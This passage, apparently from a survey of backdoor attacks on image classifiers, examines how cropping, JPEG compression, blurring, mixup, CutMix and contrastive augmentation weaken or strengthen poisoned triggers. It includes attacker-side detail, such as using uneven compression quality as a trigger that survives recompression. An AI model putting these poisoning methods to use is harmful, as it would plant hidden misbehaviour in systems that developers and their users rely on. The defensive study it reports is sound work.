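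Cropping can remove a trigger near the edge of an image. Developers commonly prepare photographs for an ImageNet classifier by shrinking the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeping only the central 224 by 224. This removes at least 16 pixels from every edge, so a 10-pixel patch in the corner disappears. A patch nearer the middle stays whole and moves by the same amount every time. If the developer used the same crop in training, the network learned the patch in its moved position, and the crop offers no protection against it. Random crops at test time would move the patch unpredictably, but they also risk cutting off the object the classifier is supposed to recognise.

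### Vision transformers

A trigger's position matters less in some vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square tiles and use self-attention to relate every tile to every other, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs by training each with a trigger in one place and testing it with the trigger in many others.

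In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, moving a 3-by-3 trigger by a few pixels sharply reduced the attack's success rate, much as Li and colleagues had found. The average over all 900 possible positions was about 10%. In ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network, the attack on ImageNet photographs also worked only close to the trigger's original position, with average success rates of 5.04% for a 3-by-3 trigger and 7.52% for a 9-by-9 one.

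The transformer divided each 224-by-224 photograph into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, and the trigger filled exactly one tile. After training with the trigger in the centre, Liu and colleagues moved it to each of the other tiles. A trigger that replaced the tile's pixels worked 99.30% of the time on average, and a faint one added to the existing pixels worked 79.76% of the time. When they varied the strength of the faint trigger, the average rose from 67.01% for the weakest version to 98.89% for the strongest.

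The corner tiles, however, were much less effective than the others, and a faint trigger trained in the top left corner worked well only in its own row and column. An ordinary *BadNets* patch on ImageNet worked on 99.93% of photographs in its original tile but averaged 1.17% over all tiles. Liu and colleagues moved the trigger only by whole tiles. Resizing or cropping would usually leave it straddling two or four tiles and change its appearance in each, so these results don't show that a transformer's backdoor would survive ShrinkPad.

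Liu and colleagues tested two operations designed for transformers on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One drops randomly chosen tiles, which resembles cropping except that the missing pieces are scattered, and the other shuffles the tiles. Dropping tiles reduced the success rate of the *BadNets* attack from 99.8% to 58.2%, and shuffling them reduced it to 55.8%. Using both reduced it to 40.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 54.0%. Dropping tiles barely affected the warping trigger of *WaNet*, whose success rate went from 92.4% to 92.2% and was still 82.4% after both operations.

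## Compressing and blurring images

JPEG compression and blurring remove fine detail but leave a trigger in place, whereas flips, crops and slight resizing weaken the trigger mainly by moving it.

### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG saves space by rounding numbers, and it rounds fine detail more coarsely than broad shapes. The encoder, the program that writes the file, does the following:

1. It converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values. It usually also halves the width and height of the colour information, because people notice lost colour detail less than lost brightness detail.
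2. It cuts the brightness and colour information into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from each value, so that mid-grey becomes 0.
3. It describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, which range from uniform brightness to an alternation at almost every pixel. This step is the discrete cosine transform. It produces 64 numbers, called coefficients, which give the strength of each pattern.
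4. It divides each coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
5. It packs these whole numbers into a file without further loss.

To open the file, the decoder multiplies each whole number by the same divisor and adds the waves back together. Nearly all the damage comes from shrinking the colour information in step 1 and rounding in step 4.

The coefficient for one wave pattern is

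F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here f(x,y) is the value in column x and row y of the block, with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 7. The numbers u and v, also from 0 to 7, give how fast the wave varies across and down the block. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for every other value.

In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the divisor is 11 for the slowest horizontal wave and 99 for the pattern that varies fastest in both directions. A flat grey block has coefficients that are all 0. Adding a faint checkerboard makes its pixels alternately 4 levels lighter and 4 levels darker. The largest coefficient is then F(7,7), which is 1/sin²(π/16), or 26.3. Dividing by 99 gives 0.27, which rounds to 0. The other coefficients are smaller and also round to 0, so the decoder produces the original flat grey block.

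The added pattern could instead be a slow wave of about the same strength, a cosine with a peak of 4 levels that fades from light on the left of the block to dark on the right. Its coefficient is 22.6, slightly lower than the checkerboard's, but the divisor is only 11. The result, 2.06, rounds to 2, and the decoder restores the wave with a peak of 3.9 levels.

| Pattern added to a flat block | Coefficient | Divisor | Before rounding | After rounding |
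|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, ±4 levels | 26.3 | 99 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Slow cosine, peak of 4 levels | 22.6 | 11 | 2.06 | 2 |
| Checkerboard, ±10 levels | 65.7 | 99 | 0.66 | 1 |

A stronger checkerboard survives. At ±10 levels, the coefficient of 65.7 is divided by 99 and rounds up to 1, which the decoder multiplies back to 99. Because this is larger than the original coefficient, the pattern is distorted, swinging by about ±24 levels in the middle of the block and less than ±1 at its corners. The threshold for survival lies between ±7 and ±8 levels, but it depends on the quality factor, which scales the whole table. In the most widely used JPEG software, quality 75 halves the divisors, and even the ±4 checkerboard then leaves a trace.

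This arithmetic shows that rounding has a threshold, but not how often an attack will succeed. Real photographs are rarely flat, and the encoder rounds the sum of the photograph's coefficient and the trigger's. If the photograph already has a top-frequency coefficient of 30, the ±4 checkerboard raises it to 56.3, which rounds to 1 instead of 0. The same trigger can therefore disappear in a patch of clear sky and leave a trace in a patch of grass. Even a surviving trace may not activate the backdoor, because the network learned the undistorted pattern. JPEG at qualities from 50 to 85 kept the success rate of Yang and colleagues' checkerboard trigger below 1% on CIFAR-10, although some of those settings would leave traces of it on a flat block.

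Triggers hidden in fine colour detail are less likely to survive JPEG compression. The encoder usually starts by halving the colour resolution through averaging, and in the standard colour table at quality 50, 51 of the 64 divisors are 99. FTrojan puts its trigger in the medium and high frequencies of the colour information, where JPEG keeps the least detail.

### Blurring as local averaging

A Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving the most weight to the pixel itself and less to pixels further away. A common small version covers 3 by 3 pixels and uses these weights, each divided by 16:

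| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

On a checkerboard, the light pixels in any such neighbourhood have half of the total weight and the dark pixels have the other half, so they cancel and the pattern disappears. In general, this blur changes the strength of a wave that runs across the picture with f cycles per pixel as follows:

strength after = strength before × cos²(πf)

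The slow cosine from the JPEG example completes one cycle in 16 pixels and keeps 96% of its strength.

Blurring removes the same proportion of a pattern whether the pattern is faint or strong, with no threshold above which the pattern is spared. Doubling the strength of a trigger therefore doubles what remains of it. A pattern that the blur cancels completely, like the checkerboard, disappears at any strength, whereas a strong enough checkerboard would survive JPEG compression.

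How well a trigger survives blurring also depends on its size. On a plain background, this blur leaves the centre pixel of a solid 3-by-3 square at full strength, the middle of each side at 75% and the corners at 56%. A wider blur would spread the square faintly over the surrounding pixels. A patch much wider than the blur loses only its sharp edges.

### Compressing a poisoned dataset

Li, Chen and Chen tested the effect of compressing every image in a dataset, poisoned or benign, in the same way before training. This is closer to ordinary practice than compressing only the test images.

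They tested three dirty-label attacks with triggers that are hard to see: FTrojan, *WaNet* (which warps the image) and BppAttack (which reduces the number of distinct colour values). Following the original attacks, they poisoned 5% of the training images for FTrojan, 10% for WaNet and 20% for BppAttack. The images were 64 pixels wide. Most of the main experiments used a learned codec, in which a pair of neural networks trained to compress and decompress images replaces JPEG's fixed waves and tables.

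All three attacks work well on uncompressed images. After compression, the success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier were 12.5% for FTrojan, 44.2% for BppAttack and 77.6% for WaNet. The table gives the results for four classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB traffic signs.

| Classifier | FTrojan, CIFAR-10 / GTSRB | BppAttack, CIFAR-10 / GTSRB | WaNet, CIFAR-10 / GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
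| ResNet-18 | 12.5% / 30.6% | 44.2% / 42.3% | 77.6% / 72.3% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 11.1% / 23.3% | 16.2% / 36.8% | 51.3% / 71.8% |
| SENet | 11.1% / 29.7% | 16.1% / 36.1% | 28.1% / 63.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 10.7% / 16.1% | 13.1% / 22.8% | 16.7% / 60.8% |

WaNet's success depended much more on the classifier than on the codec. Across JPEG, two other conventional formats and three learned codecs, its success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed between 73% and 79% with ResNet-18 and between 14% and 18% with MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. Whether the warping trigger appears to survive compression on these images therefore depends on which classifier is tested. It is not clear why the classifiers differ so much, and the gap was far smaller on traffic signs.

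Some of the low scores may mean that the trigger did nothing. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to the target class, so if the count includes them, a trigger with no effect would still score about 10%. FTrojan scored between 10.7% and 12.5%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that the study divided into eight classes, FTrojan and BppAttack both scored between 27% and 33% with all four classifiers. These very different triggers could score so similarly if the networks assigned roughly that share of faces to the target class even without a trigger. Testing compressed images without the trigger would show whether they did. GTSRB has 43 classes, so chance is unlikely to explain FTrojan's 30.6% there, which probably reflects a weak but working backdoor.

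WaNet does better than the others, probably because bending a picture shifts whole shapes slightly, and much of that change is at low spatial frequencies. Li, Chen and Chen also removed high frequencies from triggered test images without using a codec, and the success rates of the invisible attacks fell considerably. This supports the idea that compression defeats these triggers by removing fine detail. However, the frequency-domain trigger in *Check Your Other Door!* survived JPEG in both training and testing once the attacker had poisoned enough images.

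After compression, two clean-label attacks, SAA and Narcissus, had success rates of only 10.0% and 17.3% on GTSRB with ResNet-18. Both use small, finely detailed computed perturbations, which, like other clean-label triggers, have to compete with the real content of the image.

A failed dirty-label attack can still lower a network's accuracy on clean images. If compression removes the trigger from a poisoned image of a frog, the network trains on an ordinary frog labelled "deer". With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.6% without poisoning, 88.0% with compressed BppAttack images and 84.7% with compressed WaNet images. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because MobileNetV2 lost only about 2 points even though the triggers hardly worked on it. But developers should consider damaged poisoned images as a possible cause when a model's accuracy drops for no obvious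 reason.

### When the attacker does the compressing

In the attacks described so far, the attacker supplies images but doesn't control how they are compressed. But an attacker who publishes a whole dataset also chooses the encoder. Many formats let an encoder use more data for some parts of a picture than for others, much as a video call may keep a face sharp while the background loses detail. The files remain valid, and the developer opens them with ordinary software.

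Li, Chen and Chen used this freedom to preserve the parts of a picture that an existing trigger depends on. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised FTrojan's success rate from 12.5% to 94.9%, BppAttack's from 44.2% to 96.2% and WaNet's from 77.6% to 98.4%. The success rates of the two clean-label attacks recovered only partly, to 45.2% and 50.3%.

They attribute the recovery mainly to the original triggers, but one of their tests casts some doubt on this. When they removed the trigger and kept the uneven compression, the attacks still succeeded on 41% to 48% of images, about half the restored rate. Removing both brought the figure below 1%. The uneven compression seems to have become a partial trigger itself, even though the benign training images also had uneven quality to prevent this.

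Their other attack deliberately uses uneven quality as the trigger and adds no other pattern to the picture. It succeeded on at least 97% of images with every codec, classifier and dataset they tried. On CIFAR-10, it still reached 98.9% with 2% of the training images poisoned. People who tried to tell the poisoned images from benign ones were wrong about half the time.

The developer's obvious response is to compress all the images again. The next table gives attack success rates on GTSRB after another round of JPEG compression. "Coarse" and "fine" describe the pattern in which the attacker varied the quality across the image.

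| Attack | No recompression | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan, protected by the encoder | 89.3% | 25.6% | 17.9% | 10.8% |
| Uneven quality, coarse pattern | 100% | 97.1% | 95.7% | 79.6% |
| Uneven quality, fine pattern | 100% | 96.6% | 88.9% | 73.3% |

Recompression, even at quality 90, removed most of the protection that the attacker's encoder had given FTrojan. It was much less effective against the attacks built on uneven quality. At quality 50, those attacks still worked on about three-quarters of images, and clean accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

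Blurring the training images gave similar results. A 3-by-3 Gaussian blur left the coarse pattern at 100% and reduced the fine one to 93.9%. A 7-by-7 blur reduced the coarse pattern to 96.2% and the fine one to 80.7%. This test has no clean accuracy figures, so it is hard to say whether a blur strong enough to stop the attack would leave the signs readable.

The developer could also try to find the poisoned images before training. Li, Chen and Chen trained a simple detector on the images' frequency content. Guessing would score 50%, and the detector scored 86.9% on the coarse pattern and 71.0% on the fine one, but only 58.7% on FTrojan images protected by the encoder. An attacker therefore has to choose between a coarse pattern, which survives recompression better, and a fine one, which is harder to detect. These scores also depend on the defender having examples of the right pattern. A detector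 trained on the fine pattern scored 60.5% on the coarse one and 52.5% on the protected FTrojan images. A more sophisticated detector might do better.

File size might be another clue. With one learned codec, the protected FTrojan images were on average 31% larger than normally compressed ones. For the uneven-quality attack the difference was only 3%, which is too small to be much use because file size also varies with the content of the picture.

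An attacker who doesn't control the encoder can design the trigger around a codec they expect the host to use. Li, Chen and Chen did this with Narcissus, which raised its success rate under that codec from 23.5% to 67.5%. The same trigger reached only 11.1% under a different learned codec. This compares only two codecs, but here an attacker who guessed the wrong one would have gained nothing.

To judge whether compression offers any protection, a developer therefore needs to know who compressed the images last. Someone who uploads a few pictures to a website that re-encodes everything has little influence over the final files, but someone who offers a finished dataset for download has a lot. The developer can reduce that influence by recompressing the images.

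### Triggers that survive blur and compression

Faint triggers are vulnerable to blurring and compression because they depend on small differences between nearby pixels. Everyday objects used as triggers don't have this problem. To test this, Wenger and colleagues degraded their 224-pixel photographs of people wearing such objects with Gaussian blurs up to 40 pixels wide, almost a fifth of the picture's width, and with increasingly heavy JPEG compression and random noise.

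Attacks using the two largest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, still had a high success rate even when the damage to the images had visibly reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary faces. A heavy blur can remove the features that distinguish two people and still leave a dark band across the eyes. For some of the smaller objects, such as stickers and tattoos, attack success and clean accuracy fell roughly together. In both cases the defender gains little, because the settings that weaken the trigger also weaken the classifier.

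Other results fit the idea that the networks had learned something coarse. When the volunteers wore 26 other accessories, more than half of these triggered the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, with hats and headbands among those that triggered it most often. A network that responds to a hat as it does to a bandana is unlikely to be relying on the weave of the cloth. Wenger and colleagues also used a phone to film people wearing the bandana and extracted still images of their faces. The attack succeeded on 95% of these, despite new surroundings and whatever processing the phone applied. These experiments were small and used heavily poisoned training data, but the results are consistent with the fact that blurring changes large, solid shapes very little.

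Digital triggers can also be robust if they are large and plain enough. The attack in *BadDet+* targets object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. Its trigger is a solid blue square between 4 and 24 pixels wide, depending on the size of the object. At JPEG quality 25, well below what most websites use, triggered objects still received the attacker's label more than 60% of the time with both detectors tested. A detector can give one object two labels, but the detectors also found the true class for fewer than 45% of triggered objects. A version of the attack that makes objects disappear from the results was about as hard to stop.

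The solid square probably accounts for only part of this. The attacker in *BadDet+* controls the whole training process and penalises the detector whenever it correctly recognises an object carrying the trigger, which should make the backdoor stronger than poisoned images alone would. An attacker with that much control can also train the backdoor to survive compression, as *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) did by teaching a network to treat compressed and uncompressed triggers alike. A network bought already trained may therefore not behave like the networks that Li, Chen and Chen trained on compressed data.

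*BackdoorIDS* provides less direct evidence because it measures how well a detector finds triggered images. The detector covers more and more of a picture and checks for a sudden change in how a pretrained network represents it, which would suggest that the trigger has just stopped working. The researchers compressed the inputs to two backdoored networks. The first handled small pictures of house numbers and was attacked with a method called BadEncoder. Its trigger began to fail at quality 20, but apparently not at higher quality settings. The second was a version of CLIP, a large network that matches pictures with text, and was attacked with BadCLIP. For this network, the detector worked normally at high quality and failed completely below quality 40.

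The researchers suggest that high-resolution pictures lose more detail under compression than small ones. Compression might be expected to damage small pictures more, because one JPEG block covers a sixteenth of a 32-pixel picture but only 1/784 of a 224-pixel one. The two networks also differed in design and in their triggers, and either difference could have affected the result. Whatever the cause, a system that compresses its inputs heavily before checking them for triggers may disable the check, and it would be unsafe to assume that the trigger has stopped working too.

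### When compression activates the backdoor

Compression leaves traces, such as faint edges between blocks and missing fine detail, and a network can learn these traces as a trigger. In *Everyone Can Attack*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compressed only the poisoned images, using JPEG or WebP, a newer format common on websites. The attacker activates the backdoor by saving a picture in the same format, and doesn't have to design a pattern or take part in training.

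With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 99% of handwritten digits and essentially all images in CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96%. With 1% poisoned, the attack succeeded on 88% of the digits and at least 99% of the images in the other datasets. Heavier compression made a stronger trigger. At quality 30, about 50 poisoned images brought the success rate close to 100% on CIFAR-10. A clean-label version that compressed a tenth of the images in the target class also came close to 100% at that quality.

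A backdoor trained with one compression format can sometimes be triggered by another. When Yang, Nguyen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with WebP traces and tested them with JPEG, the attack worked on 92% of images. When they trained with JPEG and tested with WebP, it worked on 41%. They argue that WebP leaves smaller traces, so a network sensitive enough to learn those will also respond to JPEG's. On traffic signs, the success rates in the two directions were 97% and 100%.

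Adding JPEG compression as a defence would activate this kind of backdoor. If the defender's settings were close to the attacker's, the network would assign nearly every picture to the target class, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 would fall to about 10%, which the defender would notice at once. The problem would be harder to notice if the system normally received uncompressed pictures and only an occasional user uploaded a JPEG. Those uploads would activate the backdoor by accident, and the operator might blame the mistakes on poor image quality.

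*Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* (Duan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) assumes a more powerful attacker, who adjusts the compression and the network together during training so that the network learns to respond specifically to JPEG. They report that the backdoor also survives operations meant to clean up images.

Both attacks weaken when a host compresses the whole dataset, because the benign images acquire similar traces and the second round of compression alters the traces in the poisoned images. When Li, Chen and Chen tested this with their learned codec, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 23.2% for the attack from *Everyone Can Attack* and to 27.1% for the one by Duan and colleagues. On CelebA, the rates were 30.8% and 28.6%.

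The comparison is not quite fair to Duan and colleagues, because it replaced their jointly trained compression with a fixed JPEG step applied to the data. It tests the idea when the attacker controls only a dataset, and an attacker who trains the network may do better. An attacker who controls the encoder for the whole dataset can also reverse most of the loss. Protecting the traces in the same way as the other triggers brought both attacks back to 94–98%.

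The shared compression also has to be heavy enough, because recompression can't bring back detail that an earlier round removed. If the attacker saved the poisoned pictures at quality 30 and the host then saved everything at quality 90, the poisoned pictures would still lack detail that the benign ones have, and a network could probably learn the difference. CelebA's photographs were already JPEG files when Yang, Nguyen and colleagues attacked them, and compressing the poisoned ones again still produced a trigger that worked on every image.

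## Augmenting the images during training

Augmentation during training can weaken a backdoor or strengthen it. A random crop may cut the trigger off, so that the network never links it to the target class. But if the trigger survives in most of the altered copies, the network trains on it in many positions and against many versions of the picture, and may learn it more robustly than it would from a single fixed version.

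Whether augmentation weakens or strengthens a backdoor seems to depend mainly on whether it separates the trigger from the target label. The link between them weakens if copies without the trigger keep the target label, or if the trigger also appears with other labels. If the augmentation alters everything except the trigger, the real content becomes harder to learn from, which makes the trigger the easier cue.

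### Crops and flips

Turner and colleagues saw both effects in one experiment, a clean-label attack with frogs as the target class. They trained networks with and without a standard CIFAR-10 augmentation of random left-right flips and 2-pixel crops. Without augmentation, a trigger in one corner worked about as well as the same trigger in all four corners. With augmentation, the one-corner trigger became almost useless, while the four-corner trigger worked better than before.

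The number of crops that keep the trigger whole helps to explain the difference. A 2-pixel border allows 25 crop windows, and only nine of them keep a 3-by-3 square in the bottom right corner whole. Once flips are included, the whole square appears in its original place in just 2% of passes. With a mirrored copy in every corner, all 25 windows keep at least one copy whole, and flipping the image leaves the trigger pattern unchanged.

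This explains why the four-corner trigger survived, but not why it improved. Turner and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the ordinary task harder, because the network also has to recognise cropped and mirrored frogs, so it relies more on the trigger. In another experiment that fits this idea, they added random noise to the poisoned images and then stamped a clean trigger on top. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot of noise made it fail. They think that when the rest of the picture is nearly unreadable, a weak response to the trigger is enough during training, but not enough to override the clear content of a test photograph.

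Augmentation raised clean accuracy from 87% to 92%, so a developer would not want to give it up to avoid this. It can also change how well other defences appear to work. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) trained backdoored networks both with and without augmentation and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

### Mixing two images

Mixup and CutMix alter pictures much more than crops and flips do. Mixup blends two training images, x₁ and x₂, and their labels, y₁ and y₂:

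x_new = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y_new = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The software draws λ at random between 0 and 1 for each pair. CutMix uses the same formula for the labels but combines the pixels differently:

x_new = M ⊗ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊗ x₂

M is 0 inside a randomly placed box and 1 everywhere else, so the box shows the second image and the rest shows the first. The box's width and height are √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so it covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image unless it extends past an edge.

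Suppose mixup combines a correctly labelled image of a deer, which has a black and white patch, with a clean image of a ship at λ = 0.75. If the ship's pixels are mid-grey (128) where the patch is, the white patch pixels drop from 255 to 223 and the black ones rise from 0 to 32. The patch loses a quarter of its contrast, and the label goes from all deer to three-quarters deer. Both the contrast and the deer share of the label are proportional to λ, so a network could learn to predict that share from the patch's contrast alone.

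CutMix pastes a 16-by-16 piece of the ship image over the deer image. If the piece covers the patch, the label is still three-quarters deer, so the network has to learn from the animal. If the piece misses the patch, the patch stays at full strength. When the images swap roles, the piece pasted onto the ship may include the whole patch, but the label is only a quarter deer. The same patch can therefore appear with almost any share of "deer" in the label.

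The patch still helps predict the label. Among mixtures of a patched deer with another class, if λ is equally likely to take any value, the average label is two-thirds deer when the patch is present and one-third deer when it is absent. This calculation treats the patch as a single point in a random place and ignores boxes that hang over an edge. CutMix would therefore probably weaken such a backdoor without removing it completely.

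Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested augmentation against backdoors on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They put 4-by-4 patches on either all or a tenth of the training images in a randomly chosen target class, without changing the labels. They then measured how often the network assigned patched images from one other class to the target class. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the experiment with 20 runs instead of four.

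| Share of target class patched | Augmentation | Attack success, 2020 / 2021 | Clean accuracy, 2020 / 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Neither | 100% / 98.3% | 85% / 85.0% |
| 100% | Mixup | 100% / 99.8% | 85% / 85.3% |
| 100% | CutMix | 36% / 14.1% | 94% / 94.2% |
| 10% | Neither | 57% / 45.6% | 94% / 94.3% |
| 10% | Mixup | 42% / 23.9% | 95% / 94.4% |
| 10% | CutMix | 23% / 7.0% | 95% / 95.1% |

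When every image in the target class had a patch, mixup did not weaken the attack, while CutMix stopped most of it and raised clean accuracy by 9 points. A network that has only seen patched deer can learn to recognise the patch and ignore the deer, and it then misclassifies nearly every unpatched deer. That would lower overall accuracy by about a tenth, which is roughly the loss in the table. Turner and colleagues had already found that a network trained on a fully poisoned class misclassified the whole class when the trigger was missing.

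Mixup worked better when only a tenth of the images in the target class had a patch, probably because the network had to learn what deer look like to classify the rest. Even then, CutMix was clearly more effective. Two methods for finding and removing poisoned images before training did not help in the 2021 tests, leaving the attack success rate at 44.0% and 48.3%.

The two sets of results agree on the ranking but differ on the size of the effect. The 2021 figures are probably the better guide because they average over more runs, with different pairs of classes. Those runs also placed the patch at a random position in each image, so the network could not have depended on a fixed position.

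Borgnia and colleagues also tested more sophisticated clean-label attacks in 2021. CutMix cut the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack from 65% to 15%, and mixup cut it to 25%. For a hidden-trigger attack, whose poisoned images don't visibly contain the patch, the rate fell from 60% to 10% with CutMix and to 20% with mixup. Each figure comes from 20 trials and is a multiple of 5%, which suggests each trial counted as a single success or failure. If so, 15% means three successes in 20, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 5% to 36%.

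The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still cites the 2020 paper as evidence that mixing images dilutes triggers. The survey also describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label attacks. CutMix looks like an exception, since all of the backdoor attacks in these two papers were clean-label.

Dirty-label attacks might be harder for CutMix to stop. When the box hides the patch on a correctly labelled deer, the network can still learn about deer from the rest of the image. But a frog labelled "deer" still has the wrong label once its patch is hidden, and that label conflicts with those of thousands of correctly labelled frogs. The patch is still the only thing that predicts the label of the poisoned images, so the figures in the table may not apply to dirty-label attacks.

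### Triggers that cover the whole image

CutMix works on a small patch because the patch is usually either present or absent in the mixed image. It should do much less to break the link between trigger and label when the trigger is a pattern spread over the whole picture. If the deer supplies 75% of a mixed image, 75% of the pattern remains, at full strength, and the label is 75% deer. The amount of trigger stays in proportion to the label, as it does when mixup blends a patch.

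One test of this used Witches' Brew, an attack without a trigger that makes small computed changes to many training images so that the network misclassifies one chosen test image. Borgnia and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in 90% of runs with ordinary crops and flips, 75% with CutMix and 45% with mixup. With only 20 runs for each, the difference between 90% and 75% could be chance, but CutMix plainly did not protect the network as it had against patches. Blending four images at a time lowered the success rate to 5%, but also lowered clean accuracy by more than 4 points. An attacker who planned for the four-image blending still succeeded 55% of the time.

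*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the triggers of three clean-label attacks, with 5% of the training images poisoned. It augmented photographs from ten ImageNet classes with rotations, flips and random crops enlarged to full size.

| Trigger | Attack success without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 50-by-50 square | 15.0% | 10.5% |
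| Random noise over the whole image | 41.3% | 63.3% |
| Pattern computed separately for each image | 95.5% | 93.4% |

The square was already weak, so augmentation had little to remove. The rise for the noise trigger is more striking, and Luo and colleagues attribute it to patterns being more robust when they cover the whole image. Turner and colleagues' explanation would also fit, since the crops and rotations made the real objects harder to learn. The comparison gives only one figure per attack and doesn't show how much results varied between runs. The computed pattern also needs a control, because it sent about 46% of images to the target class even in a network without a backdoor. Some of its resistance to augmentation therefore doesn't come from what the network learned from the poisoned images.

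The same contrast appears when a defender fine-tunes an infected network on augmented images. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) found that blacking out small squares weakened a patch trigger far more than it weakened a trigger covering the whole image. Several variants in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) failed against a blended pattern, possibly for the same reason.

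### Adding noise for a formal guarantee

An attacker who knows the augmentation may find a way round it, so *DP-InstaHide* also looks for a guarantee that holds against any attack. The method averages k training images with equal weights and adds random noise of scale σ to every pixel value. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single training image can affect the outcome. Adding or removing one image can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where the number ε sets the limit.

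Borgnia and colleagues proved that making T mixed images from a dataset of n gives

ε = T × log( 1 − k/n + (k/n) e^(1/(kσ)) )

Mixing more images lowers ε, because each one contributes less to the average and the noise hides it more easily. An earlier theorem turns ε into a limit on poisoning. Suppose J measures how far the trained network is, on average, from doing what the attacker wants, with 0 meaning complete success. If the attacker changes l images, then

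J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−lε) × J(clean)

A small ε would mean that a few poisoned images could not get the attacker much closer to the goal, but ε is large at practical noise levels. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, an equal number of mixed images, four images per mix and a σ of 16/255, one of the stronger noise levels in the paper's experiments, the formula gives an ε of about 211. For a single poisoned image, the theorem then guarantees only that J will stay above e^(−211) times its original value, which is no protection. The theorem also assumes that the differences between any two images, summed over all pixel values, are at most 1. Ordinary images differ by far more, so the real limit would be even weaker.

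The method worked much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Borgnia and colleagues point out that the theorem describes the worst case, which attacks rarely reach. MaxUp trains on the hardest of several altered copies of each image, and adding noise at the 16/255 level to it completely stopped an adaptive version of Witches' Brew. That attack has no trigger, so the result is little direct evidence about backdoors.

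### Training without labels

Labelling is expensive, so developers often begin by training a network on unlabelled photographs. In contrastive learning, software makes two randomly altered copies, called views, of each photograph, using crops, flips, colour changes and often blur. The network turns every view into a list of numbers, and training pulls the lists for two views of the same photograph together while pushing those of different photographs apart. A common loss, which training tries to make small, is

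loss = −log [ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z_j)/τ) ]

Here z and z′ are the lists for two views of one photograph, and sim measures how similar two lists are. The sum covers z′ and the lists for views of other photographs, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar lists from dissimilar ones. The developer later trains a small classifier on the lists for a few labelled images.

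This is a hard setting for a patch trigger, because the network can't use the patch to match two views if a crop has removed it from one of them. But when the patch survives in both views, the network can easily use it to match them. An attacker who has put the patch on many pictures of dogs hopes the network will learn to treat the patch and dogs as similar.

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, compared several attacks under four contrastive methods, with 0.5% of the training images poisoned. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, simply pasting a 50-by-50 patch on target-class images succeeded 34% to 70% of the time. The rate was 24.8% for an ordinary network trained with labels on the same poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded less often under contrastive training (40% to 69%) than under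 training with labels (80.9%). Heavy augmentation evidently doesn't always hide a patch.

The augmentation weakened a faint frequency-domain trigger called CTRL much more, cutting its success rate to less than 5% on ImageNet-100 and between 11% and 22% on CIFAR-10. When the researchers removed blur from the augmentation, the CIFAR-10 rate rose to between 40% and 81%, so blur alone had provided much of the protection. A third attack, BLTO, seemed to withstand all the augmentation on CIFAR-10, with success rates around 99%, but its trigger looked so much like the target class that networks without a backdoor also assigned triggered images to that class 80% to 90% of the time.

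i-CutMix is a version of CutMix adapted to work without labels. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) tested it against 50-by-50 patches on ImageNet-100, averaging the results over ten target classes.

| Training method and network | Images poisoned | Attack success, without → with i-CutMix | Clean accuracy, without → with i-CutMix |
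|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3, vision transformer | 0.5% | 34.5% → 4.9% | 70.6% → 75.6% |
| MoCo-v3, vision transformer | 1.0% | 51.2% → 8.8% | 70.7% → 75.5% |
| MoCo-v2, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 14.2% → 2.5% | 50.0% → 55.4% |
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 42.0% → 7.4% | 66.5% → 67.0% |

These are good results for a defence that does not reduce accuracy, although networks trained on unpoisoned images predicted the target class less than 1% of the time. Also finding and removing poisoned images lowered the rate to that level. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023), by a separate group, also found that i-CutMix greatly reduced attack success and worked best when combined with filtering.

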